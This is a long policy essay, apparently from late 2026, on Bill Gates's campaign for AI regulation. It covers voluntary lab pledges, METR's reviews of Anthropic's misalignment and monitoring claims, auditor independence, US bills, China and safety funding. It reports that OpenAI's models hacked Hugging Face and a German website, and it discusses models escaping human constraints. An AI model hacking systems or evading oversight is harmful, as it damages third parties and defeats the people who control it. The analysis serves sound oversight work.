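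The open letter on cyber defence of 27 August 2026, published a day after Gates's essay, had far more signers, but its promises are much harder to check. According to Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning*, OpenAI hosted the letter and 154 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had hacked in July. It calls on frontier developers to give defenders model access, funding and training, and to make AI agents traceable. These are sensible requests, but the magazine's long account mentions no amounts or dates, so it would be hard to show that any signer had broken its word. The letter's main remedy is also for more organisations to use capable AI, which several signers sell.

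The voluntary pact that Olson contrasted with Gates's demands is more specific. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. They agreed to adopt internal controls, give the staff who oversee their models enough authority, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

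*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Gates could ask Satya Nadella to add Microsoft's name.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of these deadlines has passed yet, and no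 date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak. The wording on testing still lets a company decide that testing isn't appropriate. Yet President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

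### Which promises did they keep?

The 2023 commitments are the only set of the five that researchers have scored in detail. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

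The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple got 13%. The differences between promises are more useful than the ranking:

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
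| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Give safety teams resources and authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The items at the top of the table take almost no extra effort or money. A developer would describe its model's abilities anyway to attract customers, and all 16 companies earned the point for a forum by joining the same government-backed consortium. The items lower down mostly require a company to spend money, reveal something or give somebody a veto.

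Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the commitments. The paper gives that average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in a later passage, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes. Eleven companies scored zero, meaning that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that they had kept this commitment. These companies may have broken their promise, or they may have protected their weights without disclosing how, since they have good reason to keep security details from thieves.

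The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with government because it had signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. But a company can sign an agreement and still fail to report bad news promptly, as OpenAI's reported weeks of silence about the hacked German website suggest. And a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

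The newest broad assessment is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, and the best for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of very advanced AI, was a D+.

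These grades need some caution. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and the panel graded companies against what it thinks safety requires, which is usually more than they promised. A company could keep every promise and still get a D. But the grades and the earlier study, which used a very different method, show a similar pattern, with companies doing better at publishing documents than at accepting limits.

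### The promise to stop

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks, so it doesn't depend on the panel's opinions about AI. In its April 2025 revision, for example, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

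There is a reasonable argument for such conditions, because if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may end up with the same dangerous model and a less careful company in the lead. But these conditions can also undo every company's pledge at once, since the first company to release a dangerous model frees the rest to do the same. The companies made the Seoul promise without any such exception, and it was most valuable in the situation where they now want one.

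Publishing a safety framework was the easier half of the Seoul promise, and some signers didn't do it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 signers had published frameworks. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Z.ai still had none, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies had signed in Seoul under the names they used then.

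The companies' behaviour since June has been better than their revised pledges. Virtualization Review reported that OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident lasted two weeks and led to new safeguards. Anthropic has also halted and postponed training. Its decision in November to hold back new models is evidence, at least for one company, against an earlier claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

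A company that drops a pledge to pause may still pause, but it now decides when, for how long and on what evidence. Outsiders can't say it has broken its word if it doesn't pause.

### How METR checked Anthropic's claims

Anthropic has made some of the most detailed claims about its own safety, and it has let outsiders dispute them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a later report in early 2026.

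In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) accepted "low" as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

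METR also wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 70% sure the risk is low, and that METR would say "low" 80% of the time when the risk is low. If METR would also say "low" 60% of the time when the risk is higher, its verdict should raise the reader's confidence only to about 76%. If it would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to about 95%.

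METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason to distrust compliance scores based entirely on published documents, whether the scores are high or low.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic publish this. But it chose to invite METR, which had no power to make it act on the findings. The practice is spreading. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside companies. They are four of the six companies that later signed the White House accord.

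### Who should choose the auditors?

The accord could make outside checks routine, but each company will hire its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and called the problem a giant loophole. Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and she would benefit from strict rules about who can do the work.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, gives part of the answer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, described what happened when the regulator changed the rules for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

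Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether an AI model might deceive people, so an AI auditor who wants to please a client could do so even more easily. The six companies could copy most of the Gujarat arrangement without a law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.

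### Are voluntary promises still worth having?

The biggest advantage of voluntary promises is speed. Zuckerberg began thinking about the White House accord at a state dinner the week before the companies signed it, according to an unnamed source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Congress seldom moves that fast. But adding any deadlines to the accord took more than two further months, so part of the speed came from postponing the difficult details.

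Voluntary measures also let people who understand the technology test practices before legislators write them into law. METR and the companies are still learning how to judge whether an AI agent inside a company is misaligned, and a law that prescribed one method in 2024 would probably seem inadequate today. Companies can also adopt the same practice in many countries at once.

Most importantly, voluntary promises can become the basis for laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks much like the ones they promised in Seoul. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The Future of Life Institute noticed that several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The White House accord also leaves open the possibility of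 legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

One argument against voluntary promises is that there is no penalty for breaking them. A company that does so may lose some trust, but customers rarely know enough to punish it, and a rival that never made the promise loses nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five sets of promises. Google did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord. DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, signed neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul ones. By the standards of the index, voluntary promises therefore tend to apply to the companies that worry outsiders least.

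The companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would test for cyber risks and empower their safety teams. OpenAI's promises did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, and Duball cited a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier. Promises can also make the public think that a problem is under control, and these may have made stricter rules seem less urgent.

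On balance, voluntary promises are useful when they are specific and outsiders can check them. They are a poor substitute for law when keeping them would mean giving up a lead over competitors.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, has a longer record. Canadian companies launched it in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members agreed to codes of practice on safety and pollution. For many years the American programme did not require outside certification, and members faced little risk of expulsion for ignoring the codes.

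*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, and that members then improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, estimated that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more toxic pollution, weighted by how harmful it was, than comparable plants whose owners did not.

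Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that the programme reduced accidents at the average participating plant by about 69%. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave the same way, they will work hard to prevent theft of their models and to stop agents from damaging company systems, but they will be less careful to stop a stranger from using a model to make a pathogen, which is the danger Gates fears most.

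Self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect and grade every plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute's president showed the grades to a room full of chief executives, embarrassing those whose plants had done badly in front of their peers. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

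Even this had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. The institute's pressure helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

Nuclear operators had three advantages that AI developers mostly lack. They rarely competed for the same customers, so they could share what they learned. Outside experts regularly inspected each company. And the inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close a plant. But companies in both industries have one strong motive to cooperate, since a disaster at one company would probably bring harsh rules for its whole industry.

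Gates could use his access to chief executives to copy the part of the nuclear industry's approach that needs no law, by asking the accord's six signers to accept auditors they did not choose and to show one another the results. Peer pressure might work well among people who care so much about how they compare. But the owners of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored such pressure until a regulator closed the plant, and no federal regulator can yet do the same to an AI company.

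## Can he win over Washington and Beijing?

Gates has a better chance with Congress than with President Trump. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Three proposals already in Congress would do much of what Gates wants from a law on frontier models. But Trump can veto any of them, and he has called the demand for such laws a "hoax", according to Reuters.

China's government says it is preparing its own AI safety rules. Gates hoped to present his ideas to Xi Jinping in person in November, but no report of a meeting has surfaced.

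### The administration's case

Olson predicted in October that Gates's calls for regulation would put him "on a collision course with the Trump administration", which preferred lighter regulation and a voluntary pact. The prediction appears to be Olson's own judgement, since he did not attribute it to his sources. The two sides had already clashed in September, when NBC asked Gates about Trump's remark and he replied, "It's not a hoax at all." Trump had been dismissing calls for AI laws in general, not replying to Gates.

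Trump mainly argues that new restrictions would give China an advantage. Vice President JD Vance has also made an economic argument, warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". When the White House announced its accord with six AI companies in September 2026, he praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

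Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, objects to international rules in particular. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and he would presumably see the global organisation that Gates proposed in August as one.

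The argument about China has some force because the American lead is short. Gates told Qian in September that each country had at least four organisations with models at or near the frontier, and that the eight leading models were all better than the best model of about four months earlier. If the lead is four months, a rule that held back every new American model for 30 days would use up a quarter of it, and a six-month review would last longer than the lead itself.

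But a review before release mainly delays customers' access to a model. The company's researchers can keep building the next one during the review, so competition with China is a much better argument against a long pause than against the checks Gates proposes. The companies that would lose most to Chinese rivals don't seem to find that argument decisive. By late September, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slower development, according to Reuters.

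Gates also disputes the assumption that China would refuse to adopt safeguards. *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, covered his reply on NBC. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's version of the story, he expects China to support AI safety because it doesn't want to be attacked either. He thought Trump might change his mind after hearing this from him and others.

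### Can Gates persuade Trump?

Trump's officials already control the industry more tightly than their speeches suggest. Their AI task force began work in October by telling companies to report incidents, and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One bill would require government approval before an advanced model is released, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

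If they are right, Gates and Trump disagree more about whether Congress should write the rules than about whether the government should be able to hold back a model. A law could set the standard companies had to meet, let them challenge a decision in court and bind the next president too. The present arrangement gives Trump and his officials more discretion, which Trump might be reluctant to give up even if Gates convinced him that the danger was real.

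Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, as Stan reported in December. He has more reason to care about cyberattacks and engineered pandemics than about a token tax, which suggests that Gates should emphasize those threats. Gates's evidence is strongest on cyberattacks.

Gates told NBC that he wanted to meet Trump and hoped his life's work in technology would add weight to what the president was hearing from others. But he has had Trump's attention before without getting what he wanted. He spent about three hours at dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago after the 2024 election, and said afterwards that Trump had shown real interest in fighting HIV and polio. Within weeks of taking office, the administration began to dismantle USAID, the agency that ran much of America's foreign health aid. On AI, Gates would be asking Trump to reverse a public position, which is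 usually harder than protecting an existing programme.

Gates has sounded less hopeful since. CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* quotes his fairly gentle explanation: "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving." But at a *Financial Times* summit on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, he blamed the White House for an international deadlock. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he said there was little point in other countries acting without the United States, and that the only question was how many more bad incidents it would take for the administration to change its position. A month later he addressed his seven steps to Congress.

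### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and AI will probably top the new Congress's agenda, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI and jobs, chatbots and children, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

The industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). One industry group, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier models. Gates has since endorsed the essay in which Brockman and Sam Altman call for limits on AI. Gates could specifically ask Brockman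 to stop funding campaigns against politicians who write such limits into law.

Passing a law will be much harder than winning the election. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need support from many Republicans.

Republicans have broken with Trump on technology before. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from his budget bill. Supporters of Gates's fifth step could try to add it to the next defence bill, which few members would want to vote down. But Congress usually finishes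 that bill in December, and Gates wants action within 100 days.

Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Hashim and colleagues describe members of both parties attacking Jensen Huang of Nvidia in early December over chips that allegedly reached China. AI executives can brush off a difficult question from Gates in private, but would find that harder under oath. Hearings could therefore reveal some of what Gates wants disclosed, such as how many incidents companies have kept quiet, well before Congress passes a law.

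### Three bills and Gates's fifth step

The three main proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs are Democrats, and Maloy is a Republican. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. This table compares Gates's fifth step with them as Hashim and colleagues describe them:

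| | Gates's fifth step | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Review before release** | Company shares its safety evaluations with the government | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal standards | Independent organisations evaluate models, and release requires approval | Government tests models before release or internal use, against binding standards |
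| **Power to block** | Regulators can enforce restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately |
| **Evaluators inside companies** | None reported | Relies on independent organisations | Relies on independent organisations | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| **Liability** | None reported | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
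| **State laws** | No position reported | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to Gates's request. Like his fifth step, it applies when a company wants to release a model, and it gives a regulator the final decision. It also uses independent evaluators, in line with Gates's call at the *Financial Times* summit for governments to do more on third-party audits of new models. The FRONTIER Act matches his step on review and the power to block, but he also wants to prohibit some releases outright, which is hard to do without binding standards.

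The SAFE AI Act would better address the dangers Gates describes. Its tests would apply before a company used a model internally, which his fifth step does not cover. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Dario Amodei asked for embedded evaluators and a speed limit in the essay that Gates endorsed, so Gates could support the act without changing his position.

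Hashim and colleagues do not mention a ban on removable safeguards in any of the three. A regulator that can block releases might achieve much the same thing by approving a model for use on the company's own servers but refusing to let the company publish the weights. If Congress wants this, it should say so explicitly, because open-weight developers would otherwise challenge the decision in court.

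Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The new Congress begins on 3 January, so Gates's 100 days end in mid-April 2027. Even if Trump signed the bill that day, most of it would not take effect until October 2028. Only the emergency powers would be in force in time for the two major releases that Gates told the *Financial Times* summit he expected from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027. He said these might include models that raise serious concerns about loss of control.

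State laws could decide whether any of these bills passes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. One possible bargain is a federal safety law that replaces the state ones, which would give the companies a single set of rules and Trump an end to the state laws he opposes.

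ARI's September coalition letter opposes a bad version of that bargain, telling senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Gates will probably have to take a side on this if his plan advances. A single federal law would be worth having if it included the SAFE AI Act's powers, but a requirement to submit test results would not justify giving up the state laws.

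### Why worried voters may not get a law

Most Americans share Gates's unease about the pace of AI. The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought too slowly.

A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity bills, children's use of chatbots or the risk of human extinction, and each worry suggests a different law. A member of Congress can satisfy many of these voters by supporting age checks for AI companions, without ever voting on rules for frontier models.

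Voters also have to care enough to punish politicians who do nothing. Transformer's analysis of the midterms found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Even overwhelming public support can fail to change the law. In 2013, about 90% of Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to extend the checks failed because it won 54 votes to 46 and needed 60.

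Congress was slow to act on AI even as concern rose during 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One would have required incident reporting and outside audits. Democrats will control the House's timetable from January, so a bill like that should at least get a vote.

A disaster could force Congress to act, as Gates seems to expect. Congress began considering a stricter drug law in 1933 but passed it only in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The new law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, much as Gates wants for frontier models. Waiting for a similar AI disaster would be a bad plan, because the first one could kill far more people.

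### What Gates wanted to propose to Xi

Gates's staff had tentatively scheduled his meeting with Xi for November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026), which carried an interview Gates gave to Reuters in August. He had reason to think Xi would receive him, because in 2023 he was the first foreign entrepreneur to meet Xi after the pandemic. Gates thought Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am".

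China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin at a summit in Shenzhen in November, which may have made a meeting with Gates harder to arrange. Xi and Gates could still have met privately, but that seems unlikely because China's state media gave Gates's 2023 visit plenty of coverage.

Gates had two ideas to discuss. He believed China might agree to restrict the release of potentially dangerous models if the United States did so first. "The whole world would go along with that," he said. He also wanted countries to monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks. He said this monitoring would not hinder any country's technology industry.

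The first idea depends on the United States going first, which Gates has no power to bring about. At most, he could have told Xi that Congress might act and asked what China would do in return. But if Xi had said that China would match an American law, Gates could have used that answer against Trump's argument that regulation helps China.

The second idea is more practical. A pathogen that escaped from an attack on an American city would reach China too, so both governments gain if neither country's models can help make one. Compliance would still be difficult to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to create an inspectorate, partly to protect its biodefence and commercial secrets. Monitoring AI models would raise similar worries, since a detailed test of what a model can do in biology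 could help someone make a weapon.

### Would China go along?

China's recent moves give Gates some support. On 3 November its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

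China also reviews many chatbots before their public release. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with regulators. The main purpose has been to control political content, but the government could fairly easily add tests for biological and cyber risks because it already decides which chatbots may launch.

None of this proves that China would limit its best models. The planning agency said it intends to legislate, and an essay in a party journal does not bind any company. Beijing would be most reluctant to restrict open-weight models, which have won Chinese developers users around the world. It would be giving up an advantage and would probably want something in return, such as easier access to American chips.

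China's stated position on international cooperation is closer to Gates's than Washington's is. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted cooperation on AI again as Trump arrived in Shenzhen, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. This creates a political problem for Gates at home, because a warm welcome from Beijing would make it easier for Kratsios to call his global organisation a globalist scheme.

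Gates may do better with the arrangement the two governments already have. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House's announcement did not define an incident. If an AI agent from one country hacked a hospital in the other, officials would need to know whether to use the channel, how quickly, and what to disclose. A trade dispute could disrupt the dialogue, because the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January, as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January*.

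According to Fried, Gates asked in his letter for progress on international cooperation, including with China, by the time Trump hosts the 2027 G7 summit. The summit is an awkward place to pursue this because China is not a G7 member, and Trump's administration has already asked the larger G20, which does include China, not to govern AI. The summit could still serve as a deadline for American and Chinese officials to agree on what counts as an incident, which would not need a treaty, an act of Congress or a new organisation.

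## What could his money add?

Gates could match the world's largest funder of AI safety by redirecting about a ninth of his foundation's annual budget. He has shown little sign of doing so. Most of the money he has publicly committed to AI is for spreading the technology, and his one clear grant for AI safety was small.

A large gift would probably do the most good in independent testing and in defences against engineered disease. It could do less for the law he wants, because US tax rules in effect stop his foundation from paying for lobbying. Money also can't buy outside testers access to a company's unreleased models, though Gates might get them access by calling the company.

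### What has he paid for so far?

Pollard reported that the Gates Foundation will divide the $1 billion it pledged in September into about $400 million each for education and health care, and about $100 million each for agriculture and for data in languages that AI models handle badly. The health money will support tools such as one that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they missed. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that he expects the total to grow.

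The foundation also has a partnership with Anthropic worth $200 million over four years in grants, computing credits and technical help, according to CDO Magazine's *Gates Foundation and Anthropic Launch $200 Million Partnership to Expand AI Access* (2026). Judging by the title, this partnership is also meant to expand access to AI.

Suzman seems comfortable with that division of labour. In an interview reported in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026), he said the language work must continue "full speed ahead" and left the regulation of cybersecurity and children's development to governments. He also said he was not calling for a freeze on AI.

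The clear exception is a Gates Foundation grant to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that the grant would help develop "Scientist AI", a system without memory or goals of its own that could act as a check on commercial models. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but its total funding rose from $30 million in June 2025 to just over $35 million after the grant that August, so the foundation probably gave about $5 million or less. A year later, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

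Other grants are less about safety than they sound. The Gates Foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) records $114,000 towards an index of how widely people use generative AI. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 for coordinating "responsible" AI projects in African countries. There is no known grant from Gates, his foundation or his private office specifically for defending against AI-designed pathogens.

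### How big would a large gift be?

The best public estimate of AI safety philanthropy comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grantmaking platform updates regularly. Its November figures, in millions of dollars, look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
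| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

The totals are rough. They count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leave out spending by governments and the companies' own safety teams. Many of the 2026 figures are for planned spending. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

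If Gates gave $100 million a year on top of the 2026 total, he would provide about 5% of the field's money. At $1 billion a year, he would provide about 35%, as much as Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025, when the field had less money, the same two gifts would have made up 15% and 64%.

Even $1 billion is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, nearly nine times what all these funders gave the following year. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. That is about $1 billion every four days, though some of it supports ordinary search and cloud services. Gates can't outspend the companies, so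 he would have to pay for things they neglect.

Gates can certainly afford a major contribution. The foundation's 2026 budget is $9 billion, and Suzman told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he never expects it to fall below that. Gates has a personal fortune of more than $100 billion but has promised 99% of it to the foundation, which leaves him a little over $1 billion. If he keeps the promise and his fortune doesn't grow, he could spend $1 billion outside the foundation once, but not every year. Most of the "major deployment of his resources" that Axios's sources described would therefore probably have to come from the foundation, where it would compete for money with work on vaccines and polio.

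### Is money what the field lacks?

Some grantmakers think AI safety is shorter of people than of money. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few people could find and vet projects for them. Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient, estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

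On those figures, Gates would need between 10 and 33 new grantmakers, plus support staff, to give away $1 billion a year. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time employees on AI safety, or one for every $13 million. The Gates Foundation would have to hire new staff under a cap on spending on staff, systems and infrastructure, which it announced in January that its board had approved (Gates Foundation, 2026).

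One reader who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the argument puzzling. He named five established organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. If good organisations still need money, a donor could give it to them.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons for such gaps. Some groups could use more money, but less productively than other applicants. Others were waiting for staff at Coefficient Giving (CG) to review them. Some wanted a second funder because "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

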